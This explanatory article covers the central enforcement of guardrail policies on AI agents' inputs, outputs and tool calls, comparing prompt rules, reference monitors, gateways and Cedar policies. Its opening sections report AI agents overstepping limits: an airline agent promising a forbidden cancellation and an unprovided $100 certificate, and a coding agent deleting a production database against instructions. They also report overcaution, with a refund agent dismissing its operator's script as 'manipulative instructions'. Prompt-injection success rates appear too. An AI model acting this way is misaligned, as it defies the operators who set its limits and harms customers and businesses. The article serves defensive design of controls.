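# Central enforcement of guardrail policies in deployed AI agents: model inputs, outputs and tool calls

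## What is a guardrail policy, and why enforce it outside the prompt?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools (functions that look up an order, send an email or move money) and act on the results. A guardrail is a check outside the model's reasoning that can allow, block, alter or escalate the model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. A policy is the written rule that a guardrail applies. Organisations with many agents increasingly keep these checks in one shared layer, separate from each model's instructions and each agent's code.

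In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) sorts what practitioners call "policy" into six groups, from privacy law to the rules a developer trains into a model. The paper reserves the word for requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. A ban on refunds of $500 or more fits this definition, but a privacy statute doesn't until someone breaks it down into such requirements.

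### The agent loop

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which sells an enforcement product, uses the example of a customer-service agent at an online retailer. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a context made up of a system prompt in which the retailer sets out the agent's job, descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's message. The model produces a structured request to fetch the retailer's returns document, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and produces a tool call, a request to run the refund function on this order for this amount. The harness runs the function and adds the result. The model then runs a last time and writes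 a reply, which the harness sends.

The model produced text three times, and the harness did everything else, including moving the money. A language model can affect the outside world only through the software that runs its tool calls, so AWS argues that controls belong there.

Suppose the retailer lets the agent refund less than $500 on its own, and only within 90 days of the order, as in AWS's sample policies. AWS warns that without controls, such an agent could exceed its refund limit, discount products that should be exempt, or look up one customer's data during another customer's session.

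### A rule in the prompt is a request

The easiest place to put the $500 limit is in the system prompt. Writing it takes a minute, and it works most of the time. But the model computes each next word from a single sequence that contains the limit along with the customer's complaint, the returns document and the output of every earlier tool call. A marker labels the system prompt, but the marker is also text, and how much it affects the model's output depends on what the model learned in training.

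Models vary a good deal in how much weight they give the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open models on 41 conflicts between instructions, over matters such as output language and formatting. It compared splitting the opposing instructions between the system prompt and the user's message with putting both in the user's message. Three models gave the system prompt extra authority, three followed it less often than the results with both instructions in the user's message would predict, and two showed no effect of position.

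Better models are better at keeping to their instructions when other text conflicts with them. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios. When a user's message conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's task, as in indirect prompt injection, they kept to the task 69.6% of the time. Among system-prompt rules, models were least reliable at following limits on which tools they may call, which is a problem for anyone relying on such a rule to protect a refund function. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Even the top score means roughly one failure in 45, though the tests were designed to provoke failure.

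An agent can break its policy even when nobody is attacking it. In a transcript from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an airline agent offered to cancel a ticket that its policy made ineligible for cancellation, and to add a $100 travel certificate that no policy provided for. The benchmark scored the conversation as a full success because the conversation ended before the agent could carry out the offer. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues ran five fairly small models on customer-service tasks with the policy only in the prompt, and found at least 33 completed tool calls that a formal version of the same policy forbids. A language model acting as judge flagged violations in about 15% of conversations for the two smallest models and in 5% to 8% for the three larger ones. The rate would presumably fall further for frontier models, but nothing about putting a policy in the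 prompt gives a reason to expect it to reach zero.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a transcript from a refund agent whose operator's script required it to offer the customer alternatives before refunding anything. The model mistook the script's stern wording for a prompt-injection attack and announced that it would ignore "those manipulative instructions". It then escalated the customer's $899 refund to a human team because the amount exceeded its $500 limit. The operator had written both rules, and the model chose to follow only the second, though many people will agree with its choice.

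A prompt rule can also go missing before the model runs. Models read a limited amount of text at once, so the harness of a long-running agent cuts or summarises older material. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, replayed recorded agent runs under artificially tight limits to see which rules survived. Rules in the protected system prompt survived, but rules in the task's ordinary history sometimes vanished or were weakened by summarising, depending on the software. If a manager tells the refund agent halfway through a long case to stop refunding an account, that instruction is part of the ordinary history and could be lost in the same way. The recorded runs overflowed only because of the artificial limits, however. A missing rule could also make a forbidden action more likely, but the model never proposed one in 90 follow-up trials.

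Baracaldo calls relying on the prompt to enforce rules "Pretty Please" enforcement. One coding agent, for example, deleted a production database after it was clearly told to change nothing. Baracaldo would still keep the rules in the prompt. A model that has the refund limit in its context will presumably propose fewer refunds that a guardrail must then block. The mistake is to treat the prompt as the means of enforcement. *Kairos* (2026) similarly argues that defences in the prompt or the model make an agent less likely to follow injected instructions but provide no structural guarantee that it won't.

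### Other places to put the rule

In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an open format for stating where policies apply in an agent's run and what happens to their verdicts. Microsoft's criticisms of the alternatives deserve some caution because it was promoting its own solution, but they are specific and easy to test with the refund limit.

Developers can enforce a guardrail policy in application code. For example, a line in the refund function can reject any amount of $500 or more, and nothing a customer writes can override it. This approach becomes a problem when there are forty such functions, because rules written into code are hard to audit, reuse or carry over when a team changes its tools. AWS makes the same objection. Agent frameworks, ready-made kits for building agents, offer hooks, which are points where a developer can insert a check. A hook just before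 a tool call is the right place to check a refund. But each framework has its own hooks, so a retailer with agents in three frameworks has to write the limit three times, with no guarantee that the versions agree.

Text classifiers, which score a passage for toxicity, sensitive content or signs of attack, often receive only the passage. "Please refund my order in full" is harmless as text, but whether it breaks the policy depends on the order's price and purchase date, which the text doesn't include. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar make authorisation decisions by applying exact rules to structured data, and would evaluate "is 620 less than 500?" correctly every time. But they contain no model of an agent's run, so someone else must decide when to query them, which facts to collect, and what carries out the decision. Microsoft's specification is meant to supply those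 parts. AWS supplies them differently, by attaching Cedar to a gateway, a shared proxy through which agents' tool calls pass.

Ordinary access control also leaves a gap, because it determines only whether a given credential may use a given resource. That is often enough for a conventional program, but the risk of an agent's action can also depend on what the agent has already seen. Microsoft gives the example of a token for posting to the workplace chat service Slack. The token is fine for sharing a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, even though its permissions have not changed.

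### The reference monitor

Both companies are working toward a design that is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a problem at the US Air Force: people with different security clearances needed to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs on it. A barrier around the machine doesn't stop a malicious user who has legitimate access. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what is authorised for that user or program. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof and run every time. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for trusting it.

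Anderson then showed how a commercial operating system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, failed by suspending its memory check whenever its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf. The supervisor could not itself serve as the monitor because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

A rule in a prompt is a weaker safeguard because it makes the language model the checking mechanism. Text from a customer or a document can change the model's behaviour, the rule can drop out of the context, and nobody can analyse billions of parameters to the standard Anderson had in mind. A separate program that compares two numbers can meet that standard. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) follows the old design almost literally, treating the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and placing the monitor entirely outside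 it.

Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that a system check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also wary of reusing an earlier result to save time, because the authority may have changed since. For agents, this requirement is the difficult one to meet. AWS's policies cover the tool traffic that goes through its gateway, so a refund that reaches the payment system another way is not checked. *Kairos* observes that checks at the prompt, model or framework level can't cover a script that the agent writes and runs, and moves the monitor to the edge of the isolated environment in which the agent runs. Sankar and colleagues proved mathematically that their monitor allows only what its policy permits, but the retailer's protection still depends on every consequential call passing through the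 monitor.

Enforcement also depends on accurate facts. Anderson assumed that the system had already established who each user was, and left it to others to work out how. In AWS's design, the customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but order quantities and refund amounts come from the model's tool call. The policy can cap any amount the model proposes, but it can detect that the model has named the wrong order only if a trusted record identifies the right one.

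### Deciding and enforcing

A monitor decides whether to allow a request and enforces that decision, and network engineers found reasons to separate the two jobs. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) deals with routers that reserve bandwidth for some traffic ahead of other traffic. It defines a policy enforcement point, which runs on the router, and a policy decision point, which may run on a distant server. The enforcement point receives a request, sends a description of it to the decision point, and carries out the decision it gets back. It must query the decision point even when a request contains no policy information, so that nobody can escape the policy by leaving a field blank.

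In the retailer's case, the enforcement point is the harness or a gateway between the model's output and the refund function. It sends the amount, the order date and the customer's identity to the decision point. If the decision point denies the refund, the refund function never runs. Baracaldo recommends the same division for agents, with a separate policy store so that someone can change a rule without changing the application.

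### One shared layer, or rules for each agent

The retailer could enforce rules outside the prompt with a separate monitor for each agent. Sharing one enforcement layer is mainly useful because it simplifies administration. Suppose a chat agent, a telephone agent and an internal staff assistant can all issue refunds, and the finance department lowers the limit from $500 to $300. With a shared layer, one person edits one policy, and an auditor who wants to know which limit applied last March checks one history. Microsoft promises security teams a single place to write, version and audit controls. Baracaldo wants the same but finds that it does not exist yet. Current tools each handle a few types of policy, and policies can conflict, as when one forbids an agent to send email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact.

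Useful rules, however, tend to be specific to a particular business or task. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools to cover retail, airline and telecom service, and corrected them by hand. A rule about cancelling flights doesn't help a telephone company. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that schedule industrial maintenance, tests whether the values in a tool call are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the equipment. No general security team would think to write that test. An old principle of security design is also to share no more machinery than necessary, because a common mechanism has to satisfy everyone who depends on it.

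A uniform rule can suit one agent but prevent others from doing their work. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues applied one policy template to seven kinds of application and gave the agents no permission to change any records. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks consisted of changing records. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks required no changes, the success rate on those tasks did not fall.

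The two positions can be combined. *ConfGuard* can run alongside a general monitor, since the two reject different calls. *Trident* (2026) has a separate language model write a new policy for each task under a fixed root policy. That model reads only the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions, so a retrieved document cannot shape the rules, but a legitimate step outside the task's policy may need the user's approval. Yavatkar and colleagues had already suggested that, for routers, a central server handle policies of wide scope and a local decision point handle those that depend on local and fast-changing conditions, with the central server making the final decision. Under that pattern, the retailer would put the refund limit and the protection of customers' data in the shared layer, and leave the rules on when to replace a coffee machine to the team that runs the agent.

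## At which points can a policy be checked, and what does each check see?

An intervention point is a moment in an agent's run when the software running the agent pauses to check a policy. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) defines eight of these points and calls the software the host. At each point, the host describes the current state of the run, requests a verdict and carries it out. A customer's request for a refund on a $620 coffee machine passes through all eight points, but a $500 refund limit is useful at only a couple of them.

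### One refund, step by step

The first point, `agent_startup`, comes before the customer has written anything. Microsoft intends it for checks on the agent's configuration and environment, so a policy here could refuse to start a refund agent set up with an unapproved model. At `input`, the check receives the customer's message before the model does. A classifier can scan the message for abuse or signs of attack, but the check cannot apply the refund limit yet because the model has not proposed an amount.

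The `pre_model_call` check receives everything the model is about to read: the system prompt, the customer's message, the results of earlier tool calls and the definitions of the available tools. No other check covers as much of what might influence the model. It is also a lot of text to scan, and the harness resends most of it each time the model runs. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, from AWS, explains that developers using AWS's guardrail service can tag the parts of a prompt that need checking, so that the scanner can skip a trusted system prompt.

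Before the model runs, the surrounding software can also hide tools from it. When an agent requests the list of tools from AWS's gateway, the gateway leaves out any tool that the current policies would deny in every case. The refund tool stays on the list because the policy permits some refunds.

At `post_model_call`, the check receives the model's whole response before the harness acts on any of it. The response may contain text, one or more tool calls, or both, and a policy can consider them together. The `pre_tool_call` check then receives one tool call at a time, with the tool's name and exact arguments. This is the last chance to stop the money from moving, and the natural place for the limit because the amount is now a number in a known field.

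By `post_tool_call`, the tool has run and the customer has the money. The check can still withhold the tool's result from the model. In this run, that is more useful for the earlier call that fetched the returns document, because a check can look for injected instructions before the document enters the context.

The `output` check receives the finished reply. It can't reverse a refund, but it can catch problems the tool checks would miss. For example, the airline agent only promised a $100 travel certificate, so there was no tool call for a rule to block. The last point, `agent_shutdown`, covers the session's closing data and summaries, mainly for logging and audit.

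The model runs three times in this example and calls two tools, so a retailer that used every point would run 14 checks for one refund. Few policies need that many. Microsoft's worked example, an email agent that must not write to outside recipients, uses only `pre_tool_call`.

A check at the right moment also needs the right kind of rule. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content-checking service, normally inspects only a model's inputs and outputs. AWS warns that this leaves a tool's parameters unchecked between the model's decision and the tool's execution, and shows developers how to add checks on incoming messages, tool parameters and tool results. The sample code's parameter check sends each piece of text to the content guardrail and skips numbers, so it might catch a home address in a field where none belongs, but the 620 would go unchecked.

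### The four points in Microsoft Foundry

The guardrail system in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, has four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. They correspond to `input`, `pre_tool_call`, `post_tool_call` and `output` in ACS. According to Microsoft's documentation, the two tool points are still in preview, as are agent guardrails as a whole.

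Foundry's list has no points at startup or shutdown, or immediately before or after the model call. For the refund agent, the four points it does have partly make up for this, because a check can inspect the customer's message at the user-input point and the returns document at the tool-response point. But none of them lets a policy inspect the assembled context, where it could consider the message, the document and the tool definitions together.

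The two systems differ more in what happens at each point. Foundry's documented guardrails use classification models to detect risks such as violence, prompt attacks and personal information, but these classifiers don't enforce rules such as a refund limit. For an agent, Foundry can only block the content, while for a model it can also annotate the content without blocking it. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* described the architecture as evolving toward an organisation's own deterministic rules and judgments by language models. In the new system, ACS defines how policies are evaluated, a managed service evaluates them, and Foundry's runtime enforces the result.

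In Foundry, an agent without its own guardrail uses the one attached to its model. If a developer assigns a guardrail to the agent, it replaces the model's guardrail, so the agent loses any protection that the new one leaves out. A few controls have no effect on agents. One is the groundedness check, still in preview, which tests whether the material given to the model supports its reply. If a team assigns a guardrail containing this check to both a model and an agent, Foundry runs the check only for the model.

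### What ACS receives and returns

At every intervention point, ACS turns the host's description of the run into a policy input with a standard layout. For the refund, an abridged version might look like this:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "order": "A-1093", "amount": 620 }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "customer": "C-58",
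    "order_date": "2026-11-02",
    "manager_approval": false
  },
  "annotations": { "injection_score": 0.02 },
  "tool": { "name": "issue_refund", "clearance": ["internal"] }
}
```

The target is what the policy evaluates, here the arguments of the tool call. The snapshot contains any other information the host has that the policy may need, such as the customer's identity, earlier tool calls or a manager's approval. Annotations are evidence that other programs gathered before the policy ran. They might come from a classifier, a data-loss-prevention service or a language model acting as judge. The tool entry describes the tool, including labels for the sensitivity of the data it may handle.

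ACS keeps no memory from one call to the next, so an auditor who has the inputs can reproduce any decision. The host is responsible for filling each snapshot from trusted records. If the retailer wants to cap each customer's daily refunds, for example, the host has to keep the running total and put it in every snapshot.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the reference text for the version in Microsoft's toolkit, specifies that the verdict will be the same whenever the policy file, the snapshot and the outputs from those outside programs are the same. The last condition matters because a language model that supplies an annotation may label the same complaint differently on another day, which may change the verdict even though the rule that uses the annotation is exact.

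The June version of ACS has four verdicts: "allow", "deny", "warn" and "escalate". "Warn" lets the action proceed while the host records or displays a warning. "Escalate" sends the action to someone who can approve it, and the host must block the action if no approval system is available. A refund policy could use "escalate" for a $620 request and "deny" for a request more than 90 days after the order.

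In the original version, a verdict could also carry redaction instructions. The version that Microsoft has since built into its toolkit replaces those instructions with a fifth verdict, "transform". With this verdict, ACS returns an altered target, such as an order record without the card number, and the host uses it instead of the original. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* still labels this version a public preview and warns that its details may change.

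The labels let a policy handle the Slack problem, in which a permitted token becomes dangerous once the agent has read something confidential. Suppose the refund agent opens an internal fraud note about the customer. The `post_tool_call` verdict can include a label, such as "confidential", which the host stores with the data. When the agent later tries to send an email, the host lists that label in the snapshot, and the policy compares it with the email tool's clearance. If the tool is cleared only for public data, the policy returns "deny". This works only if the host keeps track of the label, because ACS keeps no record that the agent opened the note.

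### Where the check runs

The intervention points settle when a check happens, but leave open which machine or program runs it. There are four usual places.

| Place | What it can inspect | What must pass through it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gateway | The content of model requests and tool calls, and the caller's identity | Traffic from every agent to its models and tools | An extra network step, and a component on which every agent depends |
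| Proxy beside each agent | The same content, for one agent | That agent's traffic | One more program to run and update for each agent |
| Harness | Messages, tool calls and the history of the session | Every step that the harness carries out | Separate integration with each agent framework |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Activity on that machine | Special software on each machine, and little information about meaning |

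A gateway suits a central team because it can serve agents that different teams wrote in different frameworks. Agentgateway, an open-source example, covers four of ACS's eight points: before and after a model call, and before and after a tool call. Posta, in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, recommends code inside the agent for startup, input, output and shutdown, since a gateway on the network doesn't handle those steps directly. The gateway therefore needs help to run the `output` check, which might catch an unauthorised promise to a customer.

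Agentgateway's tool checks use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common protocol for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. The gateway sends each request to a policy server before the tool receives it, and sends the response to the same server before the agent receives it. Because the policy server also checks responses, it can redact them, for example by removing a card number. If one request goes to several tool servers, the gateway merges their responses first, so the policy server checks the same result that the agent will get.

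Tracking a session is harder at a gateway. To block an email because the agent has just read a customer's personal data, the gateway, or a service behind it, has to keep a history of calls and match each one to its session.

The harness already has this history, since it assembles the context and runs the tools. Posta still wants a trusted component outside the agent to keep the history and enforce the policy, because code inside the agent sits in an untrusted domain. Posta is writing on a gateway project's own blog, but the argument follows from Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. A separate program on a separate machine is easier to protect than a function inside the process that the retailer is trying to control.

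Checks in the harness don't require developers to rewrite their agents, but each framework needs its own integration. Microsoft's (2026) toolkit announcement described integrations that use frameworks' existing extension points, such as callback handlers in LangChain and task decorators in CrewAI.

A company can also store the rules centrally and run the checks inside each agent. An integration for Strands Agents, an agent framework, keeps the rules on a central server. Each agent fetches the rules assigned to it and evaluates them at the relevant steps, and an administrator can change a rule without redeploying the agent. The retailer could then have a single refund limit without a gateway, provided every team installs the integration and leaves it switched on.

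A separate proxy can run beside each agent, as its own program, and inspect the same kind of traffic as a gateway. A fault in the proxy then affects only that agent, and the proxy doesn't have to work out which agent a call came from. Engineers have long run conventional services this way, often with a proxy called Envoy, whose authorisation protocol was the basis for agentgateway's tool checks. The drawback is that every proxy has to be kept on the current version of the policy, so a retailer with forty agents has forty proxies to update.

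A check in the operating system can cover software that the harness doesn't manage, because a program normally needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. But the check receives a file name or a network address. It can't detect that an encrypted connection to the payment company carries a $620 refund, or which customer asked for it. It could therefore enforce a rule that the refund agent may never open payroll files, but not the refund limit.

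*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) ran real controls in several of these positions and found that a control's placement determines what it covers, and that no single position gives both breadth and detail.

The retailer's refund limit belongs in a gateway or the harness, where the amount is visible. If one team builds all the agents in one framework, the harness is simpler and gives the policy more information. A company whose departments build or buy their own agents will probably prefer a gateway, because its security team can then check the traffic without relying on each department's code.

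### What the vendors' products cover

AWS and Microsoft are fairly precise about which agents their products check, although a busy customer could miss the qualifications.

AWS made its policy product generally available in March 2026. Administrators store policies in an engine and attach it to a gateway (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway then blocks every tool call that no policy permits. This strict default applies only to traffic "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateways" (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). If the retailer has connected its chat agent and its staff assistant but not its telephone agent, the refund limit covers only the first two.

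On AWS, an administrator can use account permissions to require a guardrail on model calls across the whole account. If a developer forgets to attach one, AWS refuses the call. This is a much better guarantee than a written instruction to all developers, but it covers only model calls, and only in accounts where someone has turned it on.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Foundry's guardrails apply only to agents developed in Foundry Agent Service, not to other agents registered in the Foundry Control Plane, where a company keeps track of its agents. An agent can therefore be registered there without having any of Foundry's guardrails.

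Microsoft's announcements of 18 November 2026 partly loosened this limit. Microsoft says the managed policy engine beneath the guardrails works across frameworks and clouds, but Foundry automatically applies a guardrail only to supported agents on what Microsoft calls the "Foundry-hosted execution path". Developers of other agents presumably have to connect the engine themselves. A new compliance view lets administrators look for agents that lack a required protection, which should help, at least for agents visible in Foundry.

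Even inside Foundry, coverage can depend on the type of agent. A customer packages a hosted agent with its own code, and Microsoft runs it. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes a guardrail that screens the prompts these agents receive and the responses they return. A team that also needs checks on tool calls should test that they run, by sending a harmless call that the policy forbids and seeing whether Foundry blocks it.

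### Restrictions around the gateway

Since a gateway checks only what reaches it, security engineers combine it with measures that limit what an agent can do anywhere else.

An administrator can restrict which network addresses an agent can reach. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes an invoice agent that needs two services, one for payment records and one for vendor details. The administrator lists those two addresses in a policy outside the agent's code and denies everything else. Imam writes that "a tool list is not a network boundary". The administrator can first run the policy in an audit mode that observes the agent's connections, then enforce it and test it with both an approved and an unapproved address.

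The Foundry feature that Imam describes is a preview that Microsoft says customers shouldn't use in production. It also separately allows the connections that Foundry itself needs. Network rules can stop the refund agent from contacting an unknown server, but a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund go to the same address at the payment company, so the retailer still needs its refund limit.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files and resources placed there. Foundry gives each session of a hosted agent its own sandbox in a separate virtual machine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft launches hosted agents in Foundry with secure sandboxes*. An agent that makes a mistake in one customer's session therefore cannot reach the files from another customer's session. However, a sandbox does not control what the agent does with the tools it is allowed to use, so the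 agent could still issue an excessive refund.

Controlling credentials is probably the most useful of these measures for enforcing the refund limit. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, 2026) points out that an agent running on someone's laptop typically inherits that person's network access, files and any credentials in memory. The retailer can instead keep the payment system's key in the gateway, which adds it to each refund request that the policy permits. If the agent sends a request directly to the payment system, the system rejects it because the agent has no key, whether or not a guardrail notices the request. This protection fails if someone gives the agent its own key.

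## How are exact rules on tool calls written and decided?

An exact rule compares facts about a tool call, such as who is making it and for how much money, with fixed values. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a short one for a refund tool, under which only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to a limit. AWS wrote it in Cedar, its open-source language for authorisation policies. With the long identifiers shortened, and without a line confirming that a username exists, the rule looks like this:

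```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

This is a `permit` rule, which can allow a call; Cedar's only other kind, `forbid`, can block one. The three lines in parentheses set the rule's scope. The principal is whoever makes the request, here any user who has logged in through the OAuth standard. The action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway that receives the call. The `when` clause adds a condition that can use the user's login token and the arguments of the tool call.

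Suppose John's agent asks to refund $450 on order 12345. AWS's gateway takes the action from the tool's name, puts the order number and amount in the context, and attaches the claims in John's login token to the principal as tags. AWS also derives each argument's type from the tool's definition, so the gateway treats `amount` as a number before anyone writes a rule about it.

### Three refund calls

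Cedar denies a call if any `forbid` matches. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one `permit` matches and denies it if none does. Because of this default, called default deny, an engine with no policies denies every call, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out.

Another of AWS's sample rules blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
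  resource
)
when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

With both rules in force, three calls from John's agent come out as follows:

| Refund | Age of order | Does the `permit` match? | Does the `forbid` match? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | 10 days | Yes | No | Allow |
| $450 | 120 days | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| $500 | 10 days | No, because 500 is not less than 500 | No | Deny |

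A `forbid` protects against permits that someone writes later, even though the engine already denies everything by default. If a colleague adds a rule that lets every employee refund any amount, John's limit no longer has any effect, but the 90-day rule still applies. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends `forbid` for compliance requirements and for restrictions that nobody should be able to override. A `forbid` with no conditions stops every tool call through the gateway, and AWS suggests keeping one ready for emergencies.

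The order of Cedar's rules does not affect the decision, which depends only on whether any `forbid` matches and whether any `permit` matches. But in many firewalls the first matching rule decides, so moving one line can create a security hole. Cedar also evaluates each rule independently, so two teams can add rules to one engine without agreeing on where each rule goes.

However, the 90-day rule relies on an order date that comes from the model, as the refund amount does. If the model gives the wrong date, Cedar will still apply the rule exactly as written, using that date.

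### "$500 or less"

The third call in the table shows a mistake in AWS's documentation. In April 2026, the page stated the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but its code tested for an amount under 500. John should be able to refund exactly $500, but the code won't let him. AWS's guide to natural-language policies avoids this by using "less than $500" in both the sentence and the code.

The code differs from the written rule by one character, a mistake that can happen even when the same person writes both. Here, it only makes a customer with a $500 coffee machine wait for a person to approve the refund. The opposite mistake would pay out money that nobody authorised. Either mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because few refunds are for exactly $500.

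Units can cause a much larger error, because Cedar compares numbers without their units. If the refund tool counts in cents, a $450 refund arrives as 45000, and a rule that permits only amounts below 500 denies every refund of $5 or more.

AWS offers automatic translation, in which an administrator describes a rule in English and a language model writes it in Cedar. Software then checks the result against the tool definitions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. A second program, Cedar Analysis, turns each policy into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. One of AWS's examples is a policy that permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or", and because a customer has only one tier, the rule can never permit anything. In another example, one rule permits Gold customers' refunds under $100 while a second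 forbids their refunds under $500, so the first rule has no effect.

The analysis covers all the policies in an engine together, and AWS lets the administrator choose whether a finding stops a new policy from being created. But none of these checks would catch the $500 mistake, because some requests meet the condition of an amount under 500, others don't, and the condition doesn't conflict with anything. It is wrong only because it doesn't match the English sentence, which Cedar Analysis doesn't read.

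### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar can support this kind of analysis because it is a small language. It has no loops, keeps no record of earlier requests, and can match text only with simple wildcards. Evaluation therefore always finishes, and a program can analyze every request that a policy could receive.

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, gives policy authors more freedom. A Rego policy can search through nested data, match text against regular expressions, and return a structured answer, such as a list of reasons, instead of just a verdict. This freedom also makes it harder to prove what a large set of policies permits. A retailer that already uses Rego for its servers may well want to use it for agents too.

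Nvidia chose Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. According to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), one reason is that comparison between Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a program can always work out how two policies differ. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new AWS service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies.

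### Translating a whole policy document

In 2026 AWS extended its authoring tool to multi-page documents written for human staff, such as a typical retailer's returns policy. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the tool first splits the text into single rules, since one sentence often contains two requirements. It sets aside any rule that the policy language can't express, and a language model translates the rest. A compiler checks each translation, and if it finds an error, the model gets the error message and tries again.

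Before translation, AWS filters out rules that its engine can't enforce, so that the model doesn't produce a valid policy that enforces something else. "Act in the customer's best interest" isn't a rule about any particular action. "Redact Social Security numbers" requires changing the data, and this engine can only permit or deny (Microsoft's specification could do it with its "transform" verdict). A ban on weekend transfers fails because the language has no function for the day of the week.

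In AWS's own example of a $2,500 limit, "or less" is correctly translated as "less than or equal to." Most of AWS's advice to policy writers concerns sentences that seem clear to people but are ambiguous to software. For example, "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three for each customer or three for each account. AWS also warns that validation doesn't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, and leaves that judgment to the document's owner.

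*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures how often such translations go wrong, using the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its compiler splits a policy into clauses and has a language model match each clause with conditions from a fixed list, which people prepare in advance. The model does this five times. Ordinary code then checks the candidate rules against the tool definitions and keeps those that a majority of the runs produced.

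The compiler distinguishes prohibitions, which block a tool while some condition holds, from preconditions, which block it until one holds. If a fact is missing, a prohibition allows the call and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler prefers preconditions for requirements such as customer confirmation. The facts come only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's claim that the customer agreed does not count as confirmation.

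The code checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer because the rules could not work as written. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Several airline rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. After the checks and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

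A stronger model helps less than one might hope. When Yu and colleagues used a frontier model for the translation, one of its rules would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools. Language models also made mistakes when writing rules for AgentSpec, an earlier system with its own rule language. Each AgentSpec rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test and the response. Model-written rules for embodied agents, such as household robots, reached about 96% precision but only 71% recall, meaning they were seldom wrong but missed a good deal.

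Yu and colleagues then put the compiled rules in front of a fairly small open model and counted violations with a separate, handwritten set of rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

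The retail figures are better evidence for the gate than the airline figures, because a gate can also lower the violation rate by stopping an agent from doing much. The retail agent stayed almost as active as before, while the airline agent made a third as many changes, although it completed more tasks. The difference in single-attempt completion was not statistically significant on either set of tasks, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row.

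Both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change, so the number of violations depends on whether a single "yes" to a list of three changes confirms one of them or all three. The 66.3% figure is based on the first reading. Under the second, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate was 36.8%.

### Errors that the checks miss

NOMOS checks that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy. In a trial on telecom policies, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one, and this rule passed every structural check.

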